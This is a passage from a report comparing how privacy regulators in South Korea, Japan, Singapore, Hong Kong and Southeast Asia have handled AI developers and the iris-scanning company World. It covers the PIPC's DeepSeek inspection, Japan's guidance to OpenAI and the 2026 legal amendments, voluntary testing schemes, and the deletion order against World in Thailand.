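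It is less clear whether Alipay has destroyed the model. In December 2025 the commission reported on 108 orders and recommendations with deadlines in the first half of that year. Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, Meta and Others Complete Improvements* (2025) lists 103 of them, or about 95%, as carried out, but this includes cases where the company had only submitted a plan. Its examples include Meta, which removed an advertising option based on sensitive data, and several insurers, but not Alipay.

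### DeepSeek

The Chinese developer DeepSeek launched its chatbot in South Korea on 15 January 2025. It had no office or representative there, and on 31 January the PIPC sent questions to its headquarters and began its own analysis of the service. The commission's staff confirmed shortcomings in the privacy policy and found that the app communicated with third parties. On 10 February DeepSeek appointed a representative in Korea and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law when it launched. The app became unavailable in Korean app stores on 15 February.

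Accounts of DeepSeek's suspension conflict. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission adopted an order temporarily banning DeepSeek* describes it as an order, while Min's article for the IAPP calls it a voluntary withdrawal. The commission's press release settles the question. According to Fortune's *China's DeepSeek is no longer on South Korea's app stores* (2025), the commission "recommended that DeepSeek temporarily suspend its service", and DeepSeek "accepted". Nam Seok, who heads the commission's investigations bureau, said in April that the suspension had not resulted from any formal measure. So DeepSeek was legally free to refuse, but the regulator had proposed the suspension.

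The suspension was also narrower than a full ban, since it blocked only new downloads. People who already had the app or used the website could continue, and the commission could only advise them not to enter personal information.

The preliminary inspection, which ended in late April, found that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without asking them or mentioning it in its privacy policy. One of the Chinese companies was Volcano, a cloud provider affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Volcano received information about users' devices and the full text of their prompts. DeepSeek said it used Volcano to fix security weaknesses and improve the app's interface. The commission replied that neither purpose required the content of prompts, and DeepSeek blocked the transfers on 10 April, eight weeks after the app had left the stores.

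The commission estimated that DeepSeek's transfers of user data abroad affected about 1.5 million users, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas*. The article also reports about 50,000 daily users over one month, which multiplies to roughly 1.5 million. The estimate may therefore count someone who used the app every day as thirty users, and the number of separate people was probably much smaller.

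The other findings were more routine. The privacy policy was available only in Chinese and English, and it did not explain how DeepSeek destroyed data or whom to contact. It listed users' typing patterns among the data collected, but DeepSeek said it had never collected them and that the item was left over from an early draft. Users could not opt out of having their prompts used for training. DeepSeek said it did not take data from children under 14, but it did not check users' ages. Nam noted that ChatGPT and similar services also send data abroad; DeepSeek's fault was doing so without telling users or getting permission.

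On 23 April 2025 the commission adopted two kinds of recommendation for DeepSeek, which it announced the next day. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*, the commission issues corrective recommendations for clear violations, and improvement recommendations where a violation is uncertain but a company ought to change something. Its corrective recommendations were that DeepSeek establish a legal basis for its overseas data transfers, destroy the prompts held by Volcano and publish its privacy policy in Korean. Its improvement recommendations were that DeepSeek adopt the 2024 protection measures, find and delete any children's data, strengthen its security and appoint a representative in Korea.

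Several reports call all of the commission's recommendations to DeepSeek orders, a confusion that arises because the law treats a corrective recommendation as a corrective order once a company accepts it. The company has ten days to accept and, if it does, must report on its progress within 60 days. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) traces this effect to Article 63-2 of the privacy act. DeepSeek received its recommendations on 24 April and became bound by the corrective ones when it accepted them a few days later. *DeepSeek's data practices trigger regulatory action in South Korea* (Lee, 2025) reported that the commission might have opened a formal investigation if DeepSeek had refused. The commission itself distinguished the recommendations from sanctions. In PIPC's *Latest Photo News*, the DeepSeek entry announces "Status Examination Results", while the entry on the shopping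 platform Temu a month later begins "The PIPC Sanctions Temu".

DeepSeek published a Korean privacy policy on 28 April, and its app returned to the stores. The policy names the four foreign recipients. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Publishes Korean Privacy Policy... App Downloads Yet to Resume*, users who object to the transfers can email the company. This protects them less than asking for their consent before anything leaves the country. On 17 March, DeepSeek had added a way for users to refuse training, and it introduced age checks during the inspection.

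DeepSeek may not have refused any of the commission's recommendations. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes the acceptance as partial, but the item it leaves open is the destruction of the prompts at Volcano, which a commission official said staff could not verify until they had received the relevant materials. Christakis and Raj write simply that DeepSeek accepted the recommendations. The commission planned at least two follow-up checks. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* marks the matter as concluded. It reports that by 27 November 2025 the commission was presenting the case in the final round of a competition for good administrative practice, though this is weaker evidence of compliance than a published audit.

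Some of these changes might have happened without the commission, since DeepSeek was also rewriting its policies elsewhere. It added a section for European users in February and released a Japanese version in March. The end of the prompt transfers is harder to explain that way, because it followed a specific objection from the commission. The contrast with Italy also suggests that Korean pressure mattered. DeepSeek told the Italian authority that EU law did not apply to it, and Italy's ban on the company's handling of Italian users' data was still in force a year later. Christakis and Raj attribute the difference partly to the PIPC's record of tough enforcement, which made its threats credible, and partly to how much DeepSeek wanted each market. They also suggest that the company may have been forum-shopping.

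South Korea's privacy commission did not fine DeepSeek for conduct that resembles Kakao Pay's. The scale of the two cases was very different, and so was the procedure. DeepSeek went through a preliminary inspection, which aims to get a service fixed.

### Requests that went unanswered

The rights described in the previous section are of little use if nobody reads people's requests. The commission grades companies' privacy policies each year, and in 2026 it followed up with those that had scored poorly in 2025. On 9 September it recommended that five of them make improvements: the Korean AI company Wrtn Technologies, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Tesla Korea and Nike.

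Wrtn did not answer an inquiry about exercising privacy rights. Tesla replied to Korean users in English and DeepSeek in Chinese. OpenAI and Nike each had a domestic representative, as the law requires of some foreign companies. The representatives took phone calls and referred callers to an email address, but nobody answered the emails (전, 2026, *개인정보 문의에 외국어 회신*). The commission told both companies to supervise their representatives better.

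These were improvement recommendations, the weaker kind, so accepting them does not create an order. The check prompted some foreign companies to translate their instructions into Korean and make their policies easier to find. DeepSeek had published a Korean privacy policy to get back into the app stores, but seventeen months later a Korean who wrote to the company about her data could get a reply in Chinese.

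### The leak at Anthropic

On 31 October 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, reported a data leak to the PIPC, which opened a formal investigation on 10 November. *개보위, 앤트로픽 개인정보 유출 사고 정식 조사 착수* (안 and 서, 2026) reports that the leak affected about 100 Korean business accounts on Claude Enterprise, the version sold to organisations. The data included names, email addresses, account and organisation numbers, subscription tier, and figures on use and spending. According to Anthropic, a US security startup called Cathedral used a flaw in outside business software to get into Anthropic's internal systems without authorisation.

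The commission will establish how the leak happened, how much data it involved and whether Anthropic broke the law. The listed items are what any software supplier holds about its customers, with no mention of conversations with Claude. The investigation therefore resembles the commission's inquiries into retailers and phone companies, and the commission could impose a penalty without examining the model. Unlike the DeepSeek case, it began as a formal investigation, into a breach the company had already admitted.

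### Prior adequacy review

The commission also offers companies a way to settle privacy questions before launch. A company that is planning or building a service with new technology, and isn't sure how the privacy act applies, can bring its design to the commission for prior adequacy review. The two sides agree on safeguards, which may cover what the company tells users, what choice they get, how it encrypts data and how long it keeps the data. The commissioners then decide whether the plan complies with the act. The commission later checks whether the company has carried out what it agreed, and will not penalise it if it has.

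The commission began piloting its prior adequacy review service in October 2023 and issued formal rules for it in March 2024. By May 2026 it had made 20 decisions, two of them for foreign companies, according to *개보위, 사전적정성 검토 서비스 보호조치 이행 점검* (박, 2026), an article on the technology news site ZDNet Korea.

Between March and November 2026 staff checked six services that had launched after a review, using both documents and site visits:

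- face payment from Viva Republica, the company behind the finance app Toss
- Naver's personalised AI search
- Meta's use of facial recognition to detect advertisements that impersonate celebrities
- a tool from an unnamed company that writes up conversations between doctors and patients
- SK Telecom's virtual phone numbers for public surveys
- a system run by the telecom operators' association that verifies callers' numbers

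All six had put the main agreed measures in place. One company had gone further and cut the time it keeps important data by more than 75%.

The record is good, but the commission chose the six by user numbers and operating status, and all of them had volunteered for scrutiny. The check also covered only the agreed privacy measures: notice and choice, encryption, contracts with outside processors, and limits on using data for other purposes. A tool that writes up medical consultations could pass and still record a dose the doctor never mentioned, and Naver's search could pass while giving users false answers.

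In October the commission asked six businesses that it had reviewed since September 2025 about the process. All six said the review had reduced their uncertainty about the rules, though some added that a request for major design changes could delay a launch. That risk comes with the procedure's real influence over design. The procedure may be where the commission affects AI products most, because a change at the planning stage costs far less than retraining or destroying a finished model. But companies choose whether to take part, so it is least likely to reach those with the most to hide.

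The commission wants to use the review more. In July 2026 it told the president that it would combine the review, legal interpretations and letters promising no enforcement action into a single support scheme for AI projects. The new exemption for AI training, which takes effect in March 2027, will add another form of advance approval.

### Thirty-one investigators

Enforcement is slower. In the first half of 2026, the average case took 369 days from the start of the investigation to a decision. 최 (2026) reported in *개인정보위, 대형 유출 '중요사건'으로 묶는다⋯12·6·3개월 처리체계 도입* that the commission had filled 31 of its 37 investigator positions, and that few of those investigators were senior enough to lead a large case. Breach reports rose from 167 in 2022 to 447 in 2025, and there were 432 in the first six months of 2026 alone. If that pace held, there would be about 28 new reports per investigator for the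 year, though not every report leads to an investigation.

In October 2026 the commission announced a system for sorting cases by importance. It aims to decide important cases within 12 months, ordinary ones within six and minor ones within three. A case is important if it involves data on at least a million people, a hack of a major public system or serious public concern. About 15 cases met that test at the end of September. A subcommittee will handle cases with expected penalties of up to 100 million won. Of the 200 penalties the commission analysed, 107 were within that limit. Kang Dae-hyun, who coordinates investigations, conceded that some ordinary cases due in the second half of 2026 might miss the six-month target.

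The Anthropic investigation would end in November 2027 if it took the recent average time, or in May if it were handled as an ordinary case on the new timetable. Either is a long time in an industry where a company may replace its main model several times a year. The DeepSeek inspection took 12 weeks from the first questions to the findings. The commission therefore has a strong incentive to inspect AI companies and recommend changes, and to reserve formal investigations for breaches and cases like Kakao Pay's.

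The commission's investigators also have to divide their time between AI companies and much larger breaches elsewhere. The commission's record fine, 624.681 billion won, went to the online retailer Coupang for data breaches, according to PIPC's *What's New*, and was more than a hundred times what Kakao Pay had to pay.

### Heavier penalties and a missing emergency power

None of the AI cases here has led to a penalty at the top rate of 10% of total revenue, which took effect in September 2026. On the reported facts, the Anthropic leak is far below the threshold of ten million people. The rule on disobeying a corrective order could matter more, because it also covers companies that accept corrective recommendations. DeepSeek's acceptance in April 2025 put it under such an order, so it could now face the higher rate if disobeying that order led to a breach. The commission's plans, presented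 in July, also include higher penalties for companies that report a leak late or fail to contain the damage (방, 2026, *개보위, AI개발 리스크 해소 '안심 지원 체계' 구축*).

Those plans included powers that the commission does not yet have. It wants to impose recurring charges on companies that refuse to cooperate with an investigation, order them to preserve evidence, and issue emergency protective orders (안, 2026, *개보위, 개인정보 보호체계 '예방 중심' 전환*). An emergency order would let it stop a harmful practice before establishing a violation. A bill with these powers reached the National Assembly in February 2026 and was still in committee in mid-July, according to 방.

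With such a power, the commission could have ordered DeepSeek in February 2025 to stop sending prompts to Volcano, including those of people who already had the app, without waiting for the company to agree. It could also use emergency orders to stop an AI system from leaking personal data while it investigated. The objection is that the commission might be wrong, and a company that had to suspend its service on a suspicion could lose most of its Korean users before investigators decided whether it had broken the law. Investigations now take about a year.

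## Why have Japan, Singapore and Hong Kong advised more often than they have punished?

Japan's commission, the PPC, has a version of the emergency power that its Korean counterpart is asking for, but has used it only once in about 20 years, in May 2025, against a company that supplied names and addresses to members of a fraud group. Up to March 2026 it had published no order or recommendation against an AI developer, and its best-known measure on AI is a warning to OpenAI. Singapore's commission can fine companies and Hong Kong's cannot, but both have also dealt with AI mostly by writing guidelines and checking how organisations use it.

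### The warning to OpenAI

On 1 June 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared, the PPC sent administrative guidance to two companies in the OpenAI group. It acted under Article 147 of Japan's privacy act, which lets it guide and advise anyone who handles personal data. If a company ignores the guidance, the commission can make a formal recommendation and then issue an order.

The commission's summary, in the PPC's *生成AIサービスの利用に関する注意喚起等について* (2023), covers two concerns. One was that OpenAI might acquire sensitive data without consent. When collecting data for training, OpenAI was to:

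- take steps to keep sensitive data out of what it collects
- reduce whatever got in anyway, as soon as possible after collection
- delete or de-identify any it still finds, before turning the material into a training dataset
- stop collecting sensitive data from a particular site or supplier if the person concerned or the commission asks, unless it has a good reason to refuse

OpenAI also could not handle any sensitive data in prompts from users who had opted out of training. It had to tell users and non-users, in Japanese, what it used their data for.

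The PPC did not find that OpenAI had broken the law. It set out the concerns it had clearly recognised so far and said it might take further action if it found new ones. Its instructions on training covered how to collect and clean data, and it did not ask OpenAI to change any model it had already trained. It explained its restraint by saying it had weighed people's rights against the technology's public benefits, including innovation, productivity, better education and help with climate change.

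At the same time, the PPC warned users of these services. A business that enters customers' personal data into a chatbot without their consent may break the law if the provider uses the data for anything except producing the answer. The PPC advised businesses to check that the provider doesn't train on the data, and gave government offices the same advice. The Korean law professor Cho Su-young analysed much the same problem three years later.

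Japan was the second country whose regulator acted against OpenAI, a few weeks after Italy suspended ChatGPT. MLex's *Japanese privacy commission's caution about OpenAI indicates shift toward more scrutiny* called the guidance "only a slap on the hand" but described it as a sign that Japan would look at generative AI more closely. It also reported that privacy experts had mixed views on the guidance.

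The commission's published enforcement since then doesn't support this. In the year to March 2025 it gave businesses guidance or advice 395 times and made one recommendation, according to the PPC's *Summary of the FY2024 Annual Report* (2025). None of the cases it publicised involved an AI developer. They included an electricity group whose companies shared customer data, a printing firm hit by ransomware and a recruiter who telephoned construction companies under a false name.

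In fiscal 2025, Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC) gave businesses guidance or advice 455 times, made two recommendations and issued one order. The order and both recommendations went to brokers who sell lists of people's names. *個人情報保護委員会「令和7年度年次報告」のご報告* (Watanabe and Koshida, 2026), an account of the PPC's annual report by two lawyers at the Tokyo firm Miyake, mentions AI in connection with law reform and advice to businesses, and lists no measure against an AI developer. The PPC publishes details of only some cases, such as those where a widely used service is likely to harm people or a company keeps breaking the law on purpose, so it may have given an AI developer guidance without announcing it.

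### Why formal orders were so rare

Under the rules still in force, the PPC can issue an ordinary order only if a company has failed to follow a recommendation without good reason and harm to someone's important rights is imminent. An emergency order needs no prior recommendation, but its conditions are also strict. Katsuya Uga, an administrative law scholar and former Supreme Court justice, blames these conditions for the near absence of orders. In *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026), an interview with the legal magazine BUSINESS LAWYERS, he counts one emergency order in the system's 20 years and concedes that people abroad call Japanese law toothless.

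The commission could have ordered OpenAI to clean its training data in 2023 only after making a recommendation, waiting for OpenAI to disregard it and showing that serious harm was imminent. The harm from one medical record among billions of web pages is real but hard to describe as imminent. The broker, by contrast, knew that its customers were likely to use its lists for fraud.

Criminal penalties have not filled the gap. A company can generally avoid them by complying once it receives an order, and according to Uga, the police and prosecutors are busy with ordinary crime and rarely pursue such offences.

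Japan's PPC can also sanction companies informally, through publicity. The law expressly provides for naming a company only when it has violated an order, but Watanabe and Koshida note that the PPC usually names companies that receive recommendations and sometimes those that receive only guidance. It named OpenAI, for example. Being named may matter more than a small fine to a company that sells to cautious Japanese corporations.

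The PPC also has much other work. Its annual report, *令和7年度年次報告* (2026), puts its authorised staff at 237. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025*, businesses and government offices reported 19,417 data breaches to the authorities in the year to March 2026. That is about 80 for every member of the PPC's staff. Of the breaches that businesses reported directly to the commission, 77% involved only paper, typically documents that a hospital or pharmacy had handed to the wrong person.

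### What the 2026 amendments change

The amendments that the Diet passed in July 2026 loosen the conditions for orders. The PPC will be able to issue an ordinary order when important rights are at risk, and an emergency order when harm is imminent. It will be able to order a company to notify the people affected as well as to stop the violation. In ordinary cases, it will still have to issue a recommendation first. Uga would have dropped that step, because data leaked online is almost impossible to recall and the commission could still advise companies informally.

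Watanabe's *令和8年改正個人情報保護法の公布のご報告* (2026), a guide to the new act, describes two further changes that bear on AI. A contractor will have a direct duty not to use a client's data beyond the job it was hired for, and Watanabe lists training a general-purpose model on such data as a breach. Until now the law has mainly relied on clients to supervise their contractors. The commission will also be able to ask cloud hosts and platforms to help stop someone else's violation, but not order them to, as Uga thinks it should.

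The surcharge comes with the strict conditions set out earlier, and it covers four kinds of conduct:

- passing data to people likely to use it unlawfully
- acquiring data by deception or other improper means
- giving personal data to a third party without the required consent
- breaking the rules of the new exemption for statistics and AI training

The two concerns that the PPC raised with OpenAI in 2023, acquiring sensitive data without consent and failing to explain the purpose, are not on this list. Both fall under different provisions from the ban on acquiring data by deception. A developer that did either could therefore face an order, but not ordinarily a surcharge. It would risk a surcharge if it claimed the AI-training exemption and then used the data for something else, such as scoring individuals.

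The list also omits poor security. Uga gives the example of a company that spends too little on protecting data, undercuts its competitors and then suffers a leak. It keeps the money it saved, which is unfair to the competitors that paid for proper security.

The surcharge will be higher for repeat offenders and lower for companies that report themselves. It will be based on what the company received, which suits a broker with a price list better than an AI company that sells subscriptions to a model trained on millions of sources. The PPC would have to work out how much of the AI company's revenue came from the data it used unlawfully, which Watanabe expects to be difficult in practice. A Japanese counterpart of Kakao Pay that passed on its customers' data and received nothing in return would owe no surcharge.

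Members of the Diet asked what would happen to a company that supplied data to an AI developer and later learned that the developer had used it to profile people. The government replied that a supplier that had taken reasonable care would probably escape the surcharge, but that simply believing the developer would not count as reasonable care. This answer may have more effect than the surcharge, because it gives suppliers a reason to ask developers for written plans, audit rights and evidence that they can protect the data.

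Business groups opposed the tougher proposals. Japan's government limited the surcharge, calling it a "small start" that it would reconsider at each three-year review. It also dropped a plan to let approved consumer groups sue on behalf of the people affected, which companies had feared would lead to many lawsuits. Uga points out that consumer groups with similar powers file about five injunction cases a year and about one seeking collective redress. The surcharge won't apply to conduct before it takes effect, so the PPC is unlikely to collect any money from an AI company before the end of the decade.

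### Singapore's guidelines and voluntary tests

Singapore's commission does punish companies. In January 2019 it imposed penalties totalling S$1 million on a hospital group and its IT provider after hackers stole the records of 1.5 million patients. Its published decisions are mostly about companies that protected data badly or collected it without consent. None is known to have been about an AI system.

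Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission has relied on guidelines for AI. Those it issued on 1 March 2024, two years before its guidelines on generative AI, cover systems that use machine learning to make decisions about people or recommendations to a human decision-maker. The guidelines are not binding, but they show how the commission interprets the Personal Data Protection Act, so a company that departs from them takes a risk.

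The commission permits many uses of personal data. Under the business improvement exception, a streaming service can use its customers' viewing records to build or improve a recommendation system without asking them again. A bank may be able to rely on legitimate interests to look for fraud. A company generally needs its customers' consent to use a finished system on them. The commission also asks the company to tell customers which feature needs their data, what types of data it uses and which types are most likely to affect the result. The streaming service might say that it suggests films mainly based on the ones a customer has finished.

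For decisions with serious consequences, the commission suggests that companies explain more and consider involving a person. It also asks suppliers that build AI for other businesses to keep records of where the training data came from. A rejected job applicant who complained would still have to show that the employer had breached one of the Act's general duties.

The government pairs this advice with voluntary testing by companies. In May 2022 the commission and its parent agency, the IMDA, launched AI Verify, a software toolkit with process checks. A company tests its own system against 11 principles, including safety, fairness, robustness and human oversight, and gets a report it can show to customers. The toolkit has no pass mark. A later set of tools covers language models and includes attempts to provoke harmful answers. In 2025 the IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, which maintains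 the toolkit, matched 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that were using generative AI.

The tests cover matters that Singapore's privacy law does not, including whether a chatbot produces dangerous answers. Companies can skip the tests if they expect a bad result, or keep a bad result private.

### Hong Kong's model framework and compliance checks

Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, the PCPD, has gone furthest in asking for things its law does not require. In June 2024 it published *Artificial Intelligence: Model Personal Data Protection Framework* for organisations that buy and use AI rather than build it. The framework advises them to grade each system by risk, based on how much personal data it handles, how sensitive the data is, and how likely and severe the harm to people would be. Its examples of higher-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, welfare eligibility and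 medical image analysis.

The grade determines how closely people should supervise the system. For high-risk uses the PCPD recommends a "human in the loop", meaning that a person keeps control of the decision. A low-risk system can run by itself. For uses in between, the PCPD recommends a "human in command", who reviews the outputs and steps in when necessary. Hong Kong's privacy ordinance does not require anyone to supervise an algorithm, so a bank that let a model refuse loans without human supervision would ignore the PCPD's advice but would not break the law for that reason alone.

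The PCPD then asks about this advice during compliance checks. Its first round, completed in February 2024, covered 28 organisations, and its second, completed in May 2025, covered 60. The third ran from January to May 2026 and covered another 60, including banks, schools, hospitals, insurers, retailers and government departments. Half of these 60 had more than 500 employees. The PCPD's *The Privacy Commissioner's Office has Completed Compliance Checks on 60 Organisations* (2026) reports that 57 used AI, but only 24 of these collected or used personal data through it. The PCPD found no contravention of the ordinance in any of the three rounds.

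The privacy office asked about safety practices as well as privacy, although it had no power to require them. Of the 24 organisations, 23 had tested their systems beforehand for reliability, robustness and fairness, and 19 kept a human in the loop. Five had alerts for AI security problems and ran red-teaming drills, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

Through its checks, the PCPD learns about organisations that use AI in Hong Kong, but little about the companies that make the models. When people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to make indecent images in January 2026, PCPD (2026) said it was contacting the company and published advice for users. The commissioner can act more forcefully, as it did in its order against the iris-scanning company Worldcoin.

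### Explanations for the preference

Japan's regulator has issued 455 pieces of guidance and one order. The usual explanation is legal culture, since Japanese ministries have long steered companies through informal requests. But the figures would be similar if the law made orders almost impossible, which is Uga's account of what happened. Culture explains even less about Singapore and Hong Kong. Singapore's commission regularly fines companies. Hong Kong's has had the power since 2021 to investigate and prosecute people who maliciously publish others' personal details, and its officers have made arrests.

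Limited powers are part of the reason. Neither Japan's PPC nor Hong Kong's PCPD can fine an AI company. But Singapore's commission can, and it has also relied on guidelines for AI. Regulators also need a violation to punish. Only 24 of the 60 organisations in Hong Kong's latest sample used personal data in their AI systems, and the PCPD judged that all of them complied with the law.

The documents most strongly support industrial policy as the explanation. The PCPD begins its account of the 2026 checks by citing China's five-year plan and the Hong Kong government's "AI Plus" programme for spreading the technology. In Japan, the PPC's reform plan, *個人情報保護法 いわゆる3年ごと見直しの制度改正方針* (2026), cites a June 2025 cabinet decision on making more use of data, which called for an early privacy bill. Singapore's commission is part of the IMDA, the agency that promotes the industry.

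This explanation does not easily fit South Korea, whose government wants an AI industry at least as badly but whose commission, the PIPC, still ordered Alipay to destroy a model. The difference is that the PIPC has strong powers and is independent of the ministries that promote AI. A government's enthusiasm for AI probably restrains a regulator most when the regulator is part of the promoting agency, as in Singapore, or depends on a reluctant legislature for its powers, as in Japan.

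Reliance on foreign developers may also matter, but the evidence is thin, and no regulator in the three places has publicly said that it held back for fear of losing a service. Most of the leading models come from the United States and China, and a developer's records of its training data are usually there too. A small market that enforces its rules strictly could lose access to a service. For years OpenAI did not list Hong Kong among the places where it offers ChatGPT, so the PCPD had little leverage over it. Japan is in a stronger position. Its privacy act covers foreign companies that serve people in Japan, and DeepSeek's concessions in Korea suggest that a developer will change its conduct to stay in a market it values.

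### Does advice change what companies do?

The PCPD's checks provide the best evidence, because the PCPD asked similar questions in two successive years. The figures below cover organisations that used personal data in AI systems. The 2025 figures are calculated from the changes that the PCPD reported.

| Practice | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the personal data collected through AI | 79% | 29% |
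| Conduct regular audits or independent assessments | 46% | 63% |
| Train employees on AI | 75% | 83% |
| Cover AI incidents in the plan for data breaches (of those with a plan) | 32% | 41% |
| Have a governance structure for AI | 79% | 79% |
| Mention AI in the notice given when collecting data | 29% | 29% |

The number of organisations that keep personal data has fallen substantially, and deleting data protects people even if the organisation does nothing else well. All the organisations that had consulted the model framework kept a human in the loop, up from about 83% a year earlier. On this evidence, organisations that read the advice mostly follow it.

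But with only 24 organisations in the 2026 group, each accounts for about four percentage points. The rise in training is equivalent to two organisations, and the rise in audits to four. The PCPD also added five sectors in 2026, including accounting and property management, so some of the change may come from asking different organisations. And organisations that look up a regulator's framework are probably more careful to begin with.

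The unchanged rows are more informative. Fewer than one organisation in three mentioned AI in its collection notices, although doing so takes almost no effort and the PCPD had drawn attention to the subject for two years. The share that consulted the PCPD's guidance at all, about 63%, had also barely changed.

Advice can come sooner than a formal decision. The PCPD published its warning about AI agents in March 2026, while these products were still new to most offices, and Korea's commission takes about a year on average to decide a case. Guidelines also reach companies that regulators would not have time to investigate. In Japan, companies can take a plan to the PPC's business support desk before they launch, although it handled only 32 consultations in the year to March 2026.

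The effect of the 2023 warning on OpenAI is hard to determine. The PPC did not return to it in the cases it later publicised, and OpenAI also had commercial reasons to publish notices in Japanese and let users opt out of training. The Korean commission, by comparison, announced what DeepSeek had changed and what remained unresolved.

One Japanese case shows what can happen when a company does not want to comply. In the year to March 2025 the PPC inspected Chuo Business Service, a list broker that had obtained customer data stolen by a contractor's employee. The commission responded with guidance and other measures, and filed a criminal complaint because the broker had given it false reports. In September 2025, already aware of the false reports, the commission issued a recommendation to the same company for supplying personal data while knowing that the data might reach fraud groups. Those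 sales may have taken place before the guidance.

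## What happened when several Asian authorities examined the same iris-scanning company?

World, formerly called Worldcoin, scans people's eyes to certify that they are human and pays them in cryptocurrency for taking part. Between May 2024 and November 2025, authorities in Hong Kong, South Korea, Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand acted against it, each under a different law. The scanner and the offer were much the same in all five places, so the outcomes differed mostly because of the laws and the officials who applied them.

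World is a biometric identity system that involves AI, because its operators have kept face and iris images to train the models that check new users, and they promote World as protection against deepfakes and AI-driven fraud. But it is not a language model, and a regulator that can stop eye scans may still be unable to control a chatbot.

### How the Orb works

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded World. Its parent company, Tools for Humanity, built the Orb, a spherical scanner. According to Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, the Orb photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they are a unique human, and World then issues a digital credential called World ID. Asia Business Daily's *Worldcoin "Iris Data Used Only for Human Verification..."* reports that the Orb turns the iris image into a code of zeros and ones. World compares the code with those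 of earlier users and refuses anyone who has already signed up. Those it accepts can collect tokens, known as WLD, at regular intervals.

Comparing new customers with earlier ones caused much of World's legal trouble. Anyone standing beside the Orb can see that a customer is human, but World needs a record of earlier customers to know that she hasn't signed up before.

The business has kept growing. In October 2026 World began offering the check to companies that use Zoom, and it will place Orbs in their offices. People in more than 150 countries can now download its identity app, but they must still visit an Orb to prove they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*.

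### Thailand's order to delete 1.2 million people's records

The Thai PDPC identified risks in the project on 17 May 2025 and inspected a site, where it found that World had hired staff to do the scans (Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Data Protection Committee ordered suspension and deletion of iris-scan records*). In October, Thai authorities arrested several people on suspicion of running an unlicensed exchange for the tokens. DL News' *Sam Altman's World ordered to delete 1.2 million iris scans in Thailand* reported that, according to a person close to the matter, those arrested had no affiliation with World.

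On 24 November 2025 one of the PDPC's expert committees issued binding orders for World to stop collecting iris data and report back within seven days, and to delete the data of 1.2 million people so that nobody could unlawfully transfer it abroad. The digital ministry and the PDPC announced the orders together, according to The Nation's *Thailand orders halt to iris-scan crypto scheme, deletes 1.2m biometric records* (2025). They announced no fine. Biometric Update's *Thailand shuts down World iris scanning operation, orders deletion of biometrics* cites a worldwide total of 17.5 million sign-ups, which would put about 7% of World's users in Thailand.

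The committee gave two reasons, according to Brickinfo's *Thai Data Privacy Regulator Orders "World Tools for Humanity" Deletion*. First, iris data is sensitive data, so World needed valid consent, and the committee held that people who consented in exchange for cryptocurrency had not done so freely. Second, the committee found that World had an undisclosed purpose. World had told people it was only checking that they were human, but nobody could be scanned twice, so the committee concluded that the system was identifying individuals, which went beyond what people had agreed to.

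This second reason is only partly convincing. The committee was right that the system does more than check for a human eye, because World must recognise people it has already scanned to refuse a repeat scan. But World openly advertises one ID per person, and it has argued that the iris code serves only to detect duplicate sign-ups, according to Fintech News Hong Kong. A system can do that without knowing anyone's name. Whether World hid this purpose therefore depends on what the consent form and staff told people in Thailand, which the authorities' announcement doesn't describe.

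Tools for Humanity paused scanning. It said it had complied with Thai law and been open with regulators, and that the pause would hurt millions of Thais who used the technology to protect themselves from fraud.

Opas Cherdpunt, chief executive of M Vision, a business partner that provides locations for the company's Orbs, said he was gathering 500 people to petition the Central Administrative Court against the deletion order, according to Leesa-nguansuk (2025), in *Court action aims to stop World App data deletion*. He argued that deletion would cost users $31 million, or about $26 each. No ruling on the order appears to have followed.

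The case has instead become a criminal investigation. On 8 January 2026 Thailand's Department of Special Investigation (DSI), which handles serious crime, searched five places in Bangkok with staff from the PDPC's office. DSI (2026) reported that officers seized documents and four scanners from M Vision and would examine whether the devices held the iris data of the 1.2 million people. More than six weeks after the deletion order, investigators were still trying to find out where all the data had gone.

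At a press conference on 30 January, the DSI said that most participants had come for the tokens and had either misunderstood what they were consenting to or not known that World needed their consent. It is investigating possible offences under the Computer Crimes Act. DSI (2026) also linked the companies behind the project to an agreement between the digital ministry and a foreign investment fund, and the ministry handed over evidence that the parties had breached it. If investigators find that officials did anything wrong, the case will go to the anti-corruption commission. The privacy order is therefore part of a wider affair, and some of its force may come from concerns that have little to do with privacy.

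### Four other decisions

| Place and date | Who acted | People scanned | Grounds | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 22 May 2024 | PCPD | 8,302 | Excessive and unfair collection, poor notice, ten-year retention, no means of access or correction | Stop scanning |
| South Korea, 25 September 2024 | PIPC | 29,991 | Inadequate notice when collecting sensitive data, undisclosed transfers abroad, no way to request deletion | 1.104 billion won in penalties and corrective orders; scanning could continue |
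| Indonesia, 4 May 2025 | Communications and digital ministry | Not announced | Failure to register, use of another company | Suspend registration |
| Philippines, 23 September 2025 | National Privacy Commission | Not announced | Paid consent, poor transparency, excessive collection, risk of grave harm | Stop all data processing, including in the app |
| Thailand, 24 November 2025 | Thai PDPC | 1.2 million | Paid consent, undisclosed purpose | Stop scanning; delete the data |

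Hong Kong's investigation examined how the system worked in the most detail. PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner's Office Finds that the Operation of the Worldcoin Project* (2024) describes ten covert visits to six premises in December 2023 and January 2024, followed by entry with court warrants. World's privacy notice and consent form were not available in Chinese, staff did not explain the risks, and nobody checked whether participants were adults. World planned to keep face and iris images for up to ten years to train its AI models, which the PCPD found unjustified. It also held that collecting the images was excessive, because the staff operating the scanner could already see that each participant was human.

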